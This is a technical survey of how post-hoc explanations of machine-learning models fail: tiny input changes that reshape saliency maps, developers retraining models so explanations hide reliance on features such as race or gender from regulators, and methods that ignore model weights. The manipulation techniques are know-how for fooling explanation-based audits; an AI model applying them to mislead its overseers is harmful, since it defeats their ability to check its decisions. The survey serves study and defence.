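# Three failures of post-hoc explanations: input fragility, manipulated models and insensitivity to parameters

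## Post-hoc explanations and three ways they can mislead

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model made a particular prediction, produced by a separate procedure after training. Developers use these explanations to debug their models. Banks, hospitals and regulators hope to use them for the harder task of checking that a model's decisions rest on acceptable grounds. The alternative is to use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this ante-hoc explanation in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

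Between 2017 and 2019, researchers described three ways in which post-hoc explanations can mislead. A tiny change to the input can substantially change the explanation without changing the model or its prediction. A developer can build a model that performs as expected but whose explanations hide what it relies on. Some explanation methods also produce much the same explanation whatever the model has learned. Readers often confuse these problems, even though an explanation that changes too easily has the opposite defect from one that never changes.

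### Models, scores and gradients

A classifier is a model that assigns inputs to classes, such as a photograph to "dog" or "cat", or a loan application to "approve" or "reject". Its input x is a list of d numbers called features, which are pixel values for an image and might include income and age for a loan application. The model computes a class score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A final step called the softmax usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Explanation methods mostly work on the scores before that step. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred these scores because lowering the scores of all the other classes is enough to raise the probability of one class.

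We write f for the model, f(x) for its score for the class in question, and h(f, x) for the explanation. The gradient of f at x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one for each feature i. Each measures how steeply the score changes with a very small change in that feature when the others are fixed. For a neural network, the gradient takes little compute because one backward pass through the layers (backpropagation) computes all d partial derivatives.

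Most of the explanations that researchers have attacked or tested are attributions, in which h(f, x) is a list of d importance scores, one per feature. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over the pixels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat attribution as a narrow problem within a field that also includes explanations by example, rule and counterfactual (what would have had to differ for the prediction to change). Wang and colleagues point out that infinitely many lists would fit, because there are d unknown scores and only one known prediction. Each method gets a single list by adding its own assumption about what importance means.

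### The main explanation methods

The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues starts from the linear case. If f(x) = w·x + b, the size of the weight wᵢ shows how much pixel i matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. So the map is h(f, x) = |∂f/∂x|, taking the largest value across the colour channels at each pixel. Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's own value, hᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, which for a linear model is exactly what the feature adds to the score.

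Both methods break down where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This f climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives no credit to the only variable there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a neutral baseline x′ (for images, often a black one) and accumulates gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

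hᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the attribution is 1, which equals the full rise in f. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for image networks. It uses the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of small maps Aₖ, each marking where some visual pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight αₖ, then computes the heatmap as ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ). This heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet.

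*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which keeps the pixel detail by altering the backward pass. At every ReLU, it discards the signal wherever the unit was off in the forward pass or the backward signal is negative. The pictures are sharp, but they no longer show the gradient of f. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps pixel by pixel.

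Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP distributes the class score backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the features. *What is relevant in a text document?* states the principle that the relevances within each layer sum to the class score. There are several rules for dividing the score, and one common version, ε-LRP, amounts to gradient times input up to a scaling factor, as Wang and colleagues note. DeepLIFT is a related method that propagates differences from a reference input. SmoothGrad is used with other methods and averages the maps they produce for many noisy copies of x.

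LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's outputs. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) explains one prediction by fitting a simple, readable model to the classifier's behaviour around x. This usually means sampling inputs near x, recording the predictions and fitting a linear model with few non-zero coefficients, which serve as the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty, so a LIME explanation can vary even when x and f stay the same.

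SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It is based on how much the model's score changes as each feature is switched, one at a time, from a baseline to its actual value. A feature's SHAP value is the average of these changes over all possible orders of switching the features. With d features there are d! orders, so software has to approximate. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several approximations, including KernelSHAP, which uses a weighted linear regression.

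Attributions depend heavily on what it means for a feature to be "absent". Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing absent features with reference values from conditioning on the features that are present, and the two approaches agree in general only if the features are independent. Replacement can create unrealistic inputs. Real data occupy a small region of all possible inputs, called the data manifold, and a partly replaced photograph or loan application may lie well outside it. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that such inputs could distort attributions.

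### Measuring how far two explanations agree

Studies of all three failures compare one explanation with another, mostly using the same few measures. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the features by importance in each explanation and compares the rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Removing the signs from the scores first can change the result. For example, an explanation and its exact negative correlate at −1 with signs and at 1 without them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports both versions.

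Top-k overlap counts how many of the k most important features two explanations share. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) uses k = 1,000 on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. In a picture of 50,000 pixels, two random sets of 1,000 pixels would share about 20, or 2%. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the explanations as pictures, patch by patch, in brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical pictures score 1.

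To find out what counts as a low value, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise. Both versions of the rank correlation and the SSIM averaged less than 0.001 in absolute value. Noise is an easy baseline to exceed, though, because two maps of the same photograph can both show the outline of a bird, and so score well above zero, even if neither depends on what the model has learned.

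### The three failures in one notation

In input fragility, the model f stays fixed while the input x changes to x + δ, where no feature moves by more than a small amount ε. The predicted class stays the same, but the explanation h(f, x + δ) is far from h(f, x). Ghorbani and colleagues also require that a person cannot see the difference between the two images, and they search for the δ that changes the explanation most within these limits. For example, suppose f(x) is the larger of two features. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), which gives all credit to the first feature. At (0.99, 1.00) the gradient is (0, 1), which gives all credit to the second, although the score is 1.00 at both points.

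Model manipulation keeps the input x the same and replaces f with another model f̃. On real data the predictions of f̃ match those of f, but h(f̃, x) is far from h(f, x). Suppose two columns of a table are always equal in real data, and let f(x) = x₁ and f̃(x) = x₂. The models make the same prediction for every real case, but their gradients point to different columns. If a regulator would object to the first column, the developer can submit f̃ instead. Studies differ in how closely the predictions must match. Heo, Joo and Moon (*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, 2019) accept a small loss of accuracy, whereas Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, 2020) aim for the same outputs on all the data.

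The "implementation invariance" axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues requires a method to give the same attributions to any two networks that produce the same output on every input. In the toy case, f and f̃ disagree at (1, 0), a point that never occurs in the data, so the gradient can satisfy the axiom and still give them different attributions.

To test for parameter insensitivity, the tester again keeps x and replaces f, this time with a network that has the same architecture but random weights. This destroys the predictions. If h still stays much the same, it cannot have depended on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues use an edge detector as the extreme case for comparison, since it processes only the photograph and ignores f altogether. In a second test, they shuffle the training labels and train a new network on them. The network memorises the false labels, with over 95%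 accuracy on the training set, but does no better than chance on new images.

| | Input fragility | Manipulated model | Parameter insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Anyone who can alter the input, or nobody (noise) | The developer, or someone else who can replace the model | A tester |
| What they can change | The input x, slightly | The model f | The weights of f, or its training labels, at random |
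| What stays fixed | f and the predicted class | x and the predictions on real data | x and the architecture |
| What counts as failure | h changes greatly | h changes greatly and hides what the model relies on | h hardly changes |
| Is an adversary needed? | No, though one makes it worse | Yes, by definition | No |

With input fragility and with manipulated models, then, the fault is that h changes. With parameter insensitivity the fault is that it does not.

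### Stability and faithfulness

These definitions are based on two properties, stability and faithfulness. An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs with the same prediction. It is faithful if its explanations show what the prediction depends on. The edge tracer is stable, since two nearly identical photographs have nearly identical edges, but it is not faithful to anything in the model. The gradient of the "larger of two features" is unstable near the tie but faithful on both sides of it, because it identifies the feature that sets the score.

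Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one input, both before and after the attack, so it is the network that is fragile. This defence is sound, but it will not reassure a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. The doctor needs an answer that would also hold for a second, indistinguishable scan of the same tissue, and a correct measurement at one input does not provide that.

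Stability alone proves very little. An explanation method h that returned the same picture for every model and input would be immune to both input attacks and manipulated models, but it would completely fail the randomisation test.

Faithfulness is the more valuable property and is much harder to check. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors caused by the test's unnatural inputs, by the model and by the attribution method. Even with full knowledge of the model, it can be unclear which attribution is right. For f(x) = min(x₁, x₂), baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

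An explanation of a manipulated model f̃ may accurately describe how f̃ behaves across all possible inputs and still mislead about how it treats actual people, because f̃ differs from the original model only on inputs that match no real person. Whether to call the explanation unfaithful depends on which inputs one considers, and an overseer will usually care about the real ones.

### How the failures get confused

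*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys over 50 papers and treats attacks on inputs and attacks through models together. It describes an attacker as manipulating an explanation "by changing data or a model", and lists ten common attacks. An "adversarial example" changes the input x but keeps the model f. "Model manipulation" changes the model's weights so that explanations differ across a whole dataset while predictions stay close. An "adversarial model" replaces the original model, and only some explanations need to differ; a variant targets fairness metrics instead. Of the remaining attacks, two poison data, three plant a backdoor in the model that a pattern in the input can trigger, and one substitutes a misleading explanation without changing the data or the model.

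The survey does make this distinction in its details, though not in its heading. It marks what the attack changes in each of 25 works, listing 13 that change only data, six that change only the model and three that change both. The classification is not always clear-cut. The survey lists an experiment by Kindermans and colleagues under changed data, but Anders and colleagues describe the same experiment as adding a constant to the input and then adjusting the network's first layer to cancel it, which changes the model as well.

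Randomisation tests are reasonably left out of the ten attacks because they involve no attacker. Baniecki and Biecek mention them separately, as a warning against judging explanations by eye. Sarpong and Commey, by contrast, list failed randomisation tests and adversarial manipulation together as failure modes. They also write that manipulation can produce arbitrary attribution maps with negligible changes to the prediction, which is true of both doctored photographs and doctored models. The difference matters in practice because it determines whether to watch the person who supplied the photograph or the company that built the model.

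Heo and colleagues, who manipulated models, call their notion of stability "clearly different" from the one at stake in input attacks. An input attack works on one image at a time, whereas a single change to the weights altered explanations across their whole validation set. They also distinguish their work from the randomisation tests, because manipulation keeps the model accurate. Anders and colleagues make both distinctions too. Their method leaves the input unchanged, unlike earlier attacks, and preserves the model's output, which randomising the weights dramatically changes.

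The vocabulary can still confuse readers, because Heo and colleagues use "stability" for all three situations and describe the methods that fail the randomisation tests as "too stable". In that usage, one could want the same method to be more stable in one situation and less stable in another. A method that passes one test can also fail another. Grad-CAM passes the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, but the manipulated networks of Heo and colleagues still fool it.

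## Experiments that change the input and keep the model

By 2017, researchers knew that altering a photograph too slightly for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify it. Ghorbani and colleagues asked whether a similar alteration could change the explanation without changing the predicted class. Later work on input fragility builds on their experiments, which they presented at a conference in 2019.

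### The first attacks on explanations

They stated the attack as a constrained optimisation problem. For a fixed network f and image x, find the change δ that makes

D(h(f, x), h(f, x + δ))

as large as possible, subject to two conditions: |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and f predicts the same class for x + δ as for x. Here D measures how much two explanations differ.

The attacker changes the image in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase D, moves the pixel by 0.5 in that direction and trims any total change beyond ε. After 300 steps, the attacker keeps the image with the largest D among those that still have the original class. Computing the directions requires the network's weights and the second derivatives of f. These derivatives are zero in a network built from ReLUs, so Ghorbani and colleagues searched with a smoothed copy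 of the network and then tested the finished images on the original network.

They used three versions of D. The "top-k" attack reduces the importance of the k pixels that originally ranked highest. The "mass-center" attack moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as it can. The targeted attack concentrates importance in a region the attacker picks.

The main test used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained image network, classified correctly. It covered gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, with pixel changes of at most 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. For comparison, the experimenters shifted every pixel by ε, up or down at random.

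Even with this random noise at ε = 8, the explanations before and after shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels, for all three methods. The deliberate attacks were far more effective. But the noise mostly changed small pockets within the heatmaps and left their overall shape much the same. Top-1,000 overlap counts a pixel as lost even when the pixel next to it takes its place, so a low overlap does not prove that a person would read the map differently. The shift in the centre of mass matched the visible change better, and the mass-center attack produced the most visible changes.

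Integrated gradients was the most robust method on every measure. Heatmaps for the small images of CIFAR-10, another public collection, were also more robust than those for ImageNet photographs, which is consistent with a mathematical argument that fragility grows with the number of pixels. The targeted attack has no average score because each image needs its own target region. In one example, a photograph that the network correctly labelled "trailer truck", the attack moved all three heatmaps from the truck to a cloud above it.

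Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, a quite different type of explanation that links a prediction to training examples. Influence functions estimate how the error on a test image would change if a given training image had counted for more or less during training. The group trained the last layer of an Inception network to tell roses from sunflowers, using 1,000 pictures, and reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images. They then altered 200 test images in a single step, shifting every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowered the influence of the three most influential training images.

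At ε = 8, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. In one case the network's confidence in the label "sunflower" rose, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. Random noise had a much smaller effect, leaving a rank correlation of 0.8 even at a slightly larger ε of about 10. So ordinary noise in a photograph would not change this type of explanation much, although it can thoroughly reshuffle the top pixels of a gradient map.

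### Methods without gradients

LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs, so an attacker has no gradient of the explanation to follow. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for bad neighbours by trial instead. Their measure was the worst ratio of explanation change to input change near x:

L(x) = max ‖h(f, x) − h(f, x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within ε of x

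A large L means that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the explanation. No threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable values of L, so they used it only to compare methods.

On handwritten digits, small changes to the input significantly affected every method tested, LIME most of all. Even unoptimised Gaussian noise changed some explanations dramatically while barely moving the probability of the predicted class. Another experiment attacked the gradient map of a ResNet, a widely used type of image network, on a photograph of a bull mastiff. The probability of the correct breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the two heatmaps looked remarkably different.

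LIME's large values of L may overstate its sensitivity to changes in the input. LIME samples at random, and dividing by a very small ‖x − x′‖ magnifies the variation this causes.

### Steering an explanation to a chosen target

An explanation that moves under attack might simply be degrading into noise. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose what it turns into. They picked a target heatmap hᵗ and minimised

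‖h(f, x + δ) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

where f here stands for the network's whole list of class outputs. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target. The second keeps all the outputs nearly constant, which is stricter than keeping the top class, and γ sets the balance between the two. Neither term limits the size of δ, so they checked afterwards that the altered images still closely resembled the originals.

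They tested six methods on VGG-16, an older and larger network than SqueezeNet: gradient maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution (a backward pass that multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns). They ran the attack on 100 images for each method. Each run took two random ImageNet photographs and altered one to make its explanation match the other's. In one example, a picture of a dog ended up with the explanation of a picture of a cat. In another, the heatmap spelled out a sentence about its own manipulation.

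The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. Gradient maps were about as easy to manipulate on three other networks, ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. Integrated gradients, the hardest method to attack in the earlier experiments, could also be manipulated. This does not contradict Ghorbani and colleagues, who limited the change to each pixel, but it does mean that integrated gradients was robust only relative to the other two methods they tested.

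### Attacks with less access and on newer models

These gradient attacks require the network's weights, which a bank or hospital would not normally share. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents a one-step attack that uses only the network's predictions and explanations. If the network classifies a photograph as a dog, with "cat" as its second choice, the attacker finds another photograph that the network very confidently classifies as a cat. The attacker requests the explanation for that classification, keeps the pixels with the highest positive scores and blends them into the dog photograph at a strength of 3% to 15%.

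They tried this on photographs from 500 ImageNet classes, with two networks. ResNet-18 is convolutional and builds up its answer from small neighbouring areas. ViT-B16 is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. The explanation methods were gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values. They expressed the change as a percentage of the original explanation's total score, so it can exceed 100%.

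At 3% strength and with 10% of the positive pixels, the attack changed the DeepLIFT SHAP explanations of ViT-B16 by 71.9%, compared with 31.5% for Gaussian noise. On ResNet-18, the figures were 37.6% and 35.4%. When the attack used 1% or 5% of the positive pixels, noise changed the ResNet-18 explanations more than the attack did at every strength. The noise also left the images slightly closer to the originals, so the comparison, if anything, favors the attack. Small injections therefore reveal little about DeepLIFT SHAP on ResNet-18 that noise does not.

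Pesce and colleagues point out that the transformer's predictions generally changed less than ResNet-18's, while its explanations changed more. A developer who picks a network for its robust predictions cannot assume that its explanations will also be robust.

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) tested explanations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A common way to explain CLIP's predictions is to score each patch of an image by its similarity to a word such as "bench". Their attack, X-Shift, changes an image so that its patches become more similar to another word, such as "ground", while the overall prediction stays "bench". They ran it on three versions of CLIP and three image collections, and compared the top-ranked patches before and after the attack. Their score is the number of patches ranked highly both times divided by the number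 ranked highly at least once, so 1 means that the attack did not change which patches ranked highly.

| Image collection | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.551 |
| Flickr30k | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.727 |
| MS-COCO | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.583 |

No version was consistently resistant, since ViT-L/14's maps changed least on ImageNet and most on Flickr30k. "Redirect" overstates the effect, because two maps with a score of 0.450 still share about 62% of their top patches, and two with a score of 0.867 share about 93%. The reported change in class probabilities never exceeded 0.004.

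Babadi and Karimipour call X-Shift a "grey-box" attack that requires no access to the model's parameters, but each of its steps follows a gradient through the model. Those gradients are available for CLIP, whose weights anyone can download, but would be harder to get for a private system. Babadi and Karimipour also report that the part of their objective aimed at the explanation drives the shift. In their figures, however, the shift was largest without that part, when the overlap fell to 0.724, compared with 0.786 for the full objective and 0.818 for that part alone. Either the labels or the conclusion must be wrong, and it is unclear how much of the shift comes from steering the explanation.

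Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, applied the idea to detectors that decide whether a piece of music is real or AI-generated. Here the explanation is a heatmap over time and frequency. A loud sound can hide a fainter one of similar pitch, so the attack penalises added noise that exceeds the masking threshold, the level below which the music hides it. The attack needs access to the detector's gradients. The experiment covered 100 recordings, three detectors, and explanations from Grad-CAM and LRP. The altered recordings had a median score between 3.77 and 4.43, depending on the detector, on PESQ, a standard measure of sound quality that runs up to 4.5. An attack that ignored human hearing lowered the median to about 2.8.

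SpecTTTra, a recent attention-based detector built for synthetic music, resisted the attacks best. Its mean rank across the nine combinations of detector and attack was 7.83, compared with 4.17 for the convolutional VGGish and 3.00 for the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), where a low rank means an easy target. These ranks are relative, so SpecTTTra's explanations may have been steady or only less unsteady than the others. The score behind the ranking also multiplies the change in the explanation by the sound quality of the altered recording. The masking attack left SpecTTTra's recordings with the lowest quality of the three, so part of its good rank may reflect audible noise. Dense rock and electronic tracks were easier to attack than sparse classical ones, probably because they have more sound to hide the noise in.

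These results do not show that any one family of networks is safe. Transformers did worse than a convolutional network on images, and on music they ranked both first and last.

### Whether the model or the method is at fault

*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) describes two views of unstable explanations. Some researchers treat the instability as a technical defect in the explanation method. Others attribute it to the model, whose behaviour can change abruptly from one input to the next. Ghorbani and colleagues take the second view, because a gradient map is correct before and after the attack.

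This is true, but any procedure gives the correct value of whatever it computes. An edge detector correctly finds the edges in both photographs, and nobody would defend it as an explanation of the network on those grounds. The defence works only if the reader wants to know the slope at a single point.

Most readers want to know the reason for the prediction, and they easily mistake a gradient map for that reason. For example, *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) says of one attacked image that the network now classifies a monarch butterfly as such because of some green leaves in the background and not because of its wings. The gradient map shows only that the score would respond most steeply to small changes in the leaf pixels. The score could still depend almost entirely on the wings. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves warn that users often read a heatmap as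 a causal account, for instance that a tumour is malignant because of the highlighted section.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right answer depends on the purpose. An engineer debugging a network needs an exact trace from output to input, including any background noise the network picks up. Someone who wants to understand the disease as well as the network needs the features that the network uses consistently around that input. They argue that this second reader may need an explanation that is steadier than the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that a faithful explanation of an overly sensitive model will also be sensitive, so a steadier explanation loses some faithfulness. An explanation can also be more sensitive than the model it describes, in which case the explanation method is the likely cause.

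Experiments that hold either the explanation method or the model fixed show that both affect how stable explanations are. With the same SqueezeNet and the same photographs, integrated gradients resisted attack better than plain gradients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier on two-dimensional data, but for a small neural network their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its predictions under worst-case input changes, often makes heatmaps steadier under noise, but can also make them fluctuate more when the network's outputs hardly change.

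The effects of the model and the explanation method also interact. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared three networks that diagnose chest X-rays. They kept the images the same, trained the networks further, and measured how much each heatmap overlapped with the earlier one, using 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, another relative, DenseNet201 was the most stable, with 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. They call this a complete reversal, which overstates it, since ResNet50V2 came last both times. The choice of method probably also affects which model appears most stable when the input changes. The finding that SpecTTTra resisted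 attack therefore covers only the methods tested, Grad-CAM and LRP, and another method could rank the models differently.

Explanations are sometimes fragile because the question they address has no stable answer, rather than because of a flaw in the model or the method. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that no single attribution method can in general both tell people how to get a different decision and be robust to small changes in the input.

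Suppose a lender approves loans below £1,000 and above £3,000, and refuses everything between. For someone who asked for £1,900, the shortest route to approval is to ask for less. For someone who asked for £2,100, it is to ask for more. Let a negative score mean "ask for less" and a positive score "ask for more". If the score changes gradually with the amount, it must pass through zero somewhere between the two, which would wrongly mean that the amount does not matter there. To avoid zero, the score has to jump from negative to positive. Fokkema and colleagues suggest letting the explanation contain several attributions at once, so that an applicant in the middle would see both routes. The same remedy would suit a model that takes the larger of two nearly equal features, since either one would have been enough.

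### Reading a changed explanation

If an overseer finds that two almost identical scans receive the same diagnosis but quite different heatmaps, an explanation of one input may not apply to similar inputs. This matters even if nobody is attacking the system. Hancox-Li (2020) points out in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that all measurements have finite precision, so the same patient could have produced many slightly different inputs. It would be unwise to use the highlighted region as a guide to where to look in the next patient.

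An overseer can't infer the developer's intentions from a fragile explanation. An attacker could change the explanations of SqueezeNet, VGG-16 and CLIP, which are standard public models that nobody built to hide anything. A strange heatmap also doesn't prove that someone tampered with the scan, because random noise was enough to replace most of the top pixels in a gradient map.

It is also hard to say which of the two heatmaps is right. The unaltered image has no special standing, because a slightly different exposure would have made one of its neighbours the original. The more sensible-looking heatmap isn't necessarily right either, because networks sometimes rely on backgrounds. Ghorbani and colleagues describe their altered heatmaps as highlighting features that people would not consider important. A cloud above a truck fits that description, but a heatmap that highlights it could still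 be accurate.

LIME and SHAP approximate how a model's outputs vary near a point, without describing its internal workings. Hancox-Li therefore argues that inspecting the model cannot show which of two neighbouring explanations describes its mechanics better. Deciding between them would require a model whose reasons were already known, and nobody knew the reasons of the image and audio networks in these attacks.

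## Experiments that change the model and keep its predictions

An input attack requires someone to tamper with each input, but a developer who controls the model can change the explanations without altering any inputs. Heo and colleagues imagine a regulator examining a network that predicts people's incomes. The regulator can check the network's accuracy on held-out data, but needs an explanation method to check whether it relies on race. A developer who knows that the model is biased could fix it, or could alter it until the explanations no longer show the bias.

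They tried this on a public dataset of personal incomes. LRP explanations of the original network gave high importance to race and sex. Explanations of the altered network did not, although its accuracy was essentially the same. A regulator who receives only the altered network has no original to compare it with.

### Moving heatmaps across a whole dataset

In their main experiments, Heo and colleagues further trained three public image networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, on ImageNet. The extra training rewarded both correct classifications and misleading heatmaps. Three versions of it aimed to make the heatmaps uninformative. The first aimed to highlight the frame of every picture, the second to lower the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and the third to move the heatmap's centre of mass away from its original position. A fourth version aimed to swap the explanations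 of two classes, so that in a picture containing both an African elephant and a fire engine, the heatmap for "elephant" would highlight the fire engine.

They made each change once to mislead LRP and once to mislead Grad-CAM, which gave 24 altered networks. They tested the first three changes on 10,000 validation photographs that were not used in the extra training, and the swap on 200 composite pictures. The table gives the percentage of images on which each change succeeded, measured with the explanation method it targeted.

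| Change to the heatmap | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Highlight the frame | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Fade the top pixels | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Fade the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Move the centre of mass | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Move the centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
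| Swap, elephant's heatmap | LRP | 94.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Swap, elephant's heatmap | Grad-CAM | 1.0 | 76.0 | 4.0 |
| Swap, fire engine's heatmap | LRP | 95.0 | 31.5 | 0.0 |
| Swap, fire engine's heatmap | Grad-CAM | 70.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 |

The uninformative heatmaps were fairly easy to produce, appearing on more than half of the photographs in 17 of the 18 combinations. Swapping two classes was much harder and depended on the network. It worked on about 95% of photographs for LRP on VGG19, but on 0% to 4% for DenseNet121.

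Heo and colleagues suspect that their threshold for a successful swap was too strict, because some of DenseNet121's heatmaps had visibly moved towards the wrong object. They set all their thresholds by comparing scores with pictures, so the percentages partly reflect their judgement of what a fooled heatmap looks like. They suspect that the network's complexity may also matter, but three networks are too few to establish this.

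Some of the changes also distorted explanations from methods they did not target. The VGG19 network that swapped LRP explanations also swapped Grad-CAM explanations on 96.5% of images. Changes aimed at Grad-CAM affected other methods less often. When ResNet50's Grad-CAM heatmaps moved to the frame, its LRP heatmaps moved there on only 0.8% of images. An auditor using a different method would therefore have caught some of these networks and missed others.

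Heo and colleagues report a loss of around 2 percentage points in top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's first choice is right. The average loss over the 24 networks was 1.6 points and the largest was 3.1. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.0% at worst, and the lower figure would not look suspicious to someone who hadn't seen the original.

Accuracy is a loose measure of whether a model has kept its predictions, because two networks with the same accuracy can be right about different photographs. Heo and colleagues checked whether the swap had damaged the two classes involved, using 50 validation photographs of each. Most of the results stayed close to the originals, but in one VGG19 network accuracy on fire engines fell from 94% to 78%, a loss of eight photographs. Heo and colleagues attribute such differences to the small samples. That may be right, since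 this was the largest change in twelve comparisons, but a drop of that size is hard to dismiss altogether.

Anders and colleagues applied a stricter standard for matching outputs and trained altered networks whose heatmaps took the shape of the number 42. They used small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), and everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10). The explanation methods were gradient maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP.

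On test images, the structural similarity between the altered heatmaps and the picture of a 42 was about 0.8. The reported change in accuracy was about 0.2%. That is about right for the two simpler datasets, where accuracy fell by 0.01 to 0.24 points, but too low for CIFAR-10, where it fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The outputs also changed more on CIFAR-10 than on the other two. The manipulation still reduced accuracy less than in the ImageNet experiments, although the tasks were also easier.

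A developer who can make a heatmap display the number 42, which would deceive no one, could presumably also make it display something plausible. For a simple loan model with redundant inputs, Anders and colleagues moved the apparent importance from gender to income and taxes without changing any of the model's decisions.

### Whether the networks still relied on the same pixels

The changed heatmaps in these results might be correct, because further training might change how a network recognises a streetcar. They are misleading only if the network still depends on the same features as before.

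Heo and colleagues tested this with a DenseNet121 network that had been altered so that its Grad-CAM heatmaps gave less weight to the pixels they had originally ranked highest. They gradually disturbed each photograph, starting with the regions that a given heatmap ranked highest, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. If a heatmap correctly identifies what the network uses, the score should fall quickly. They averaged the results over 10,000 validation photographs.

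When they used the original network's heatmaps to choose which regions to disturb, the scores of the original and altered networks fell almost identically. When they used the altered network's heatmaps, both scores fell more slowly than when they disturbed regions at random. So the altered network still seemed to rely on the original regions, and its own heatmaps identified those regions less well than random selection did.

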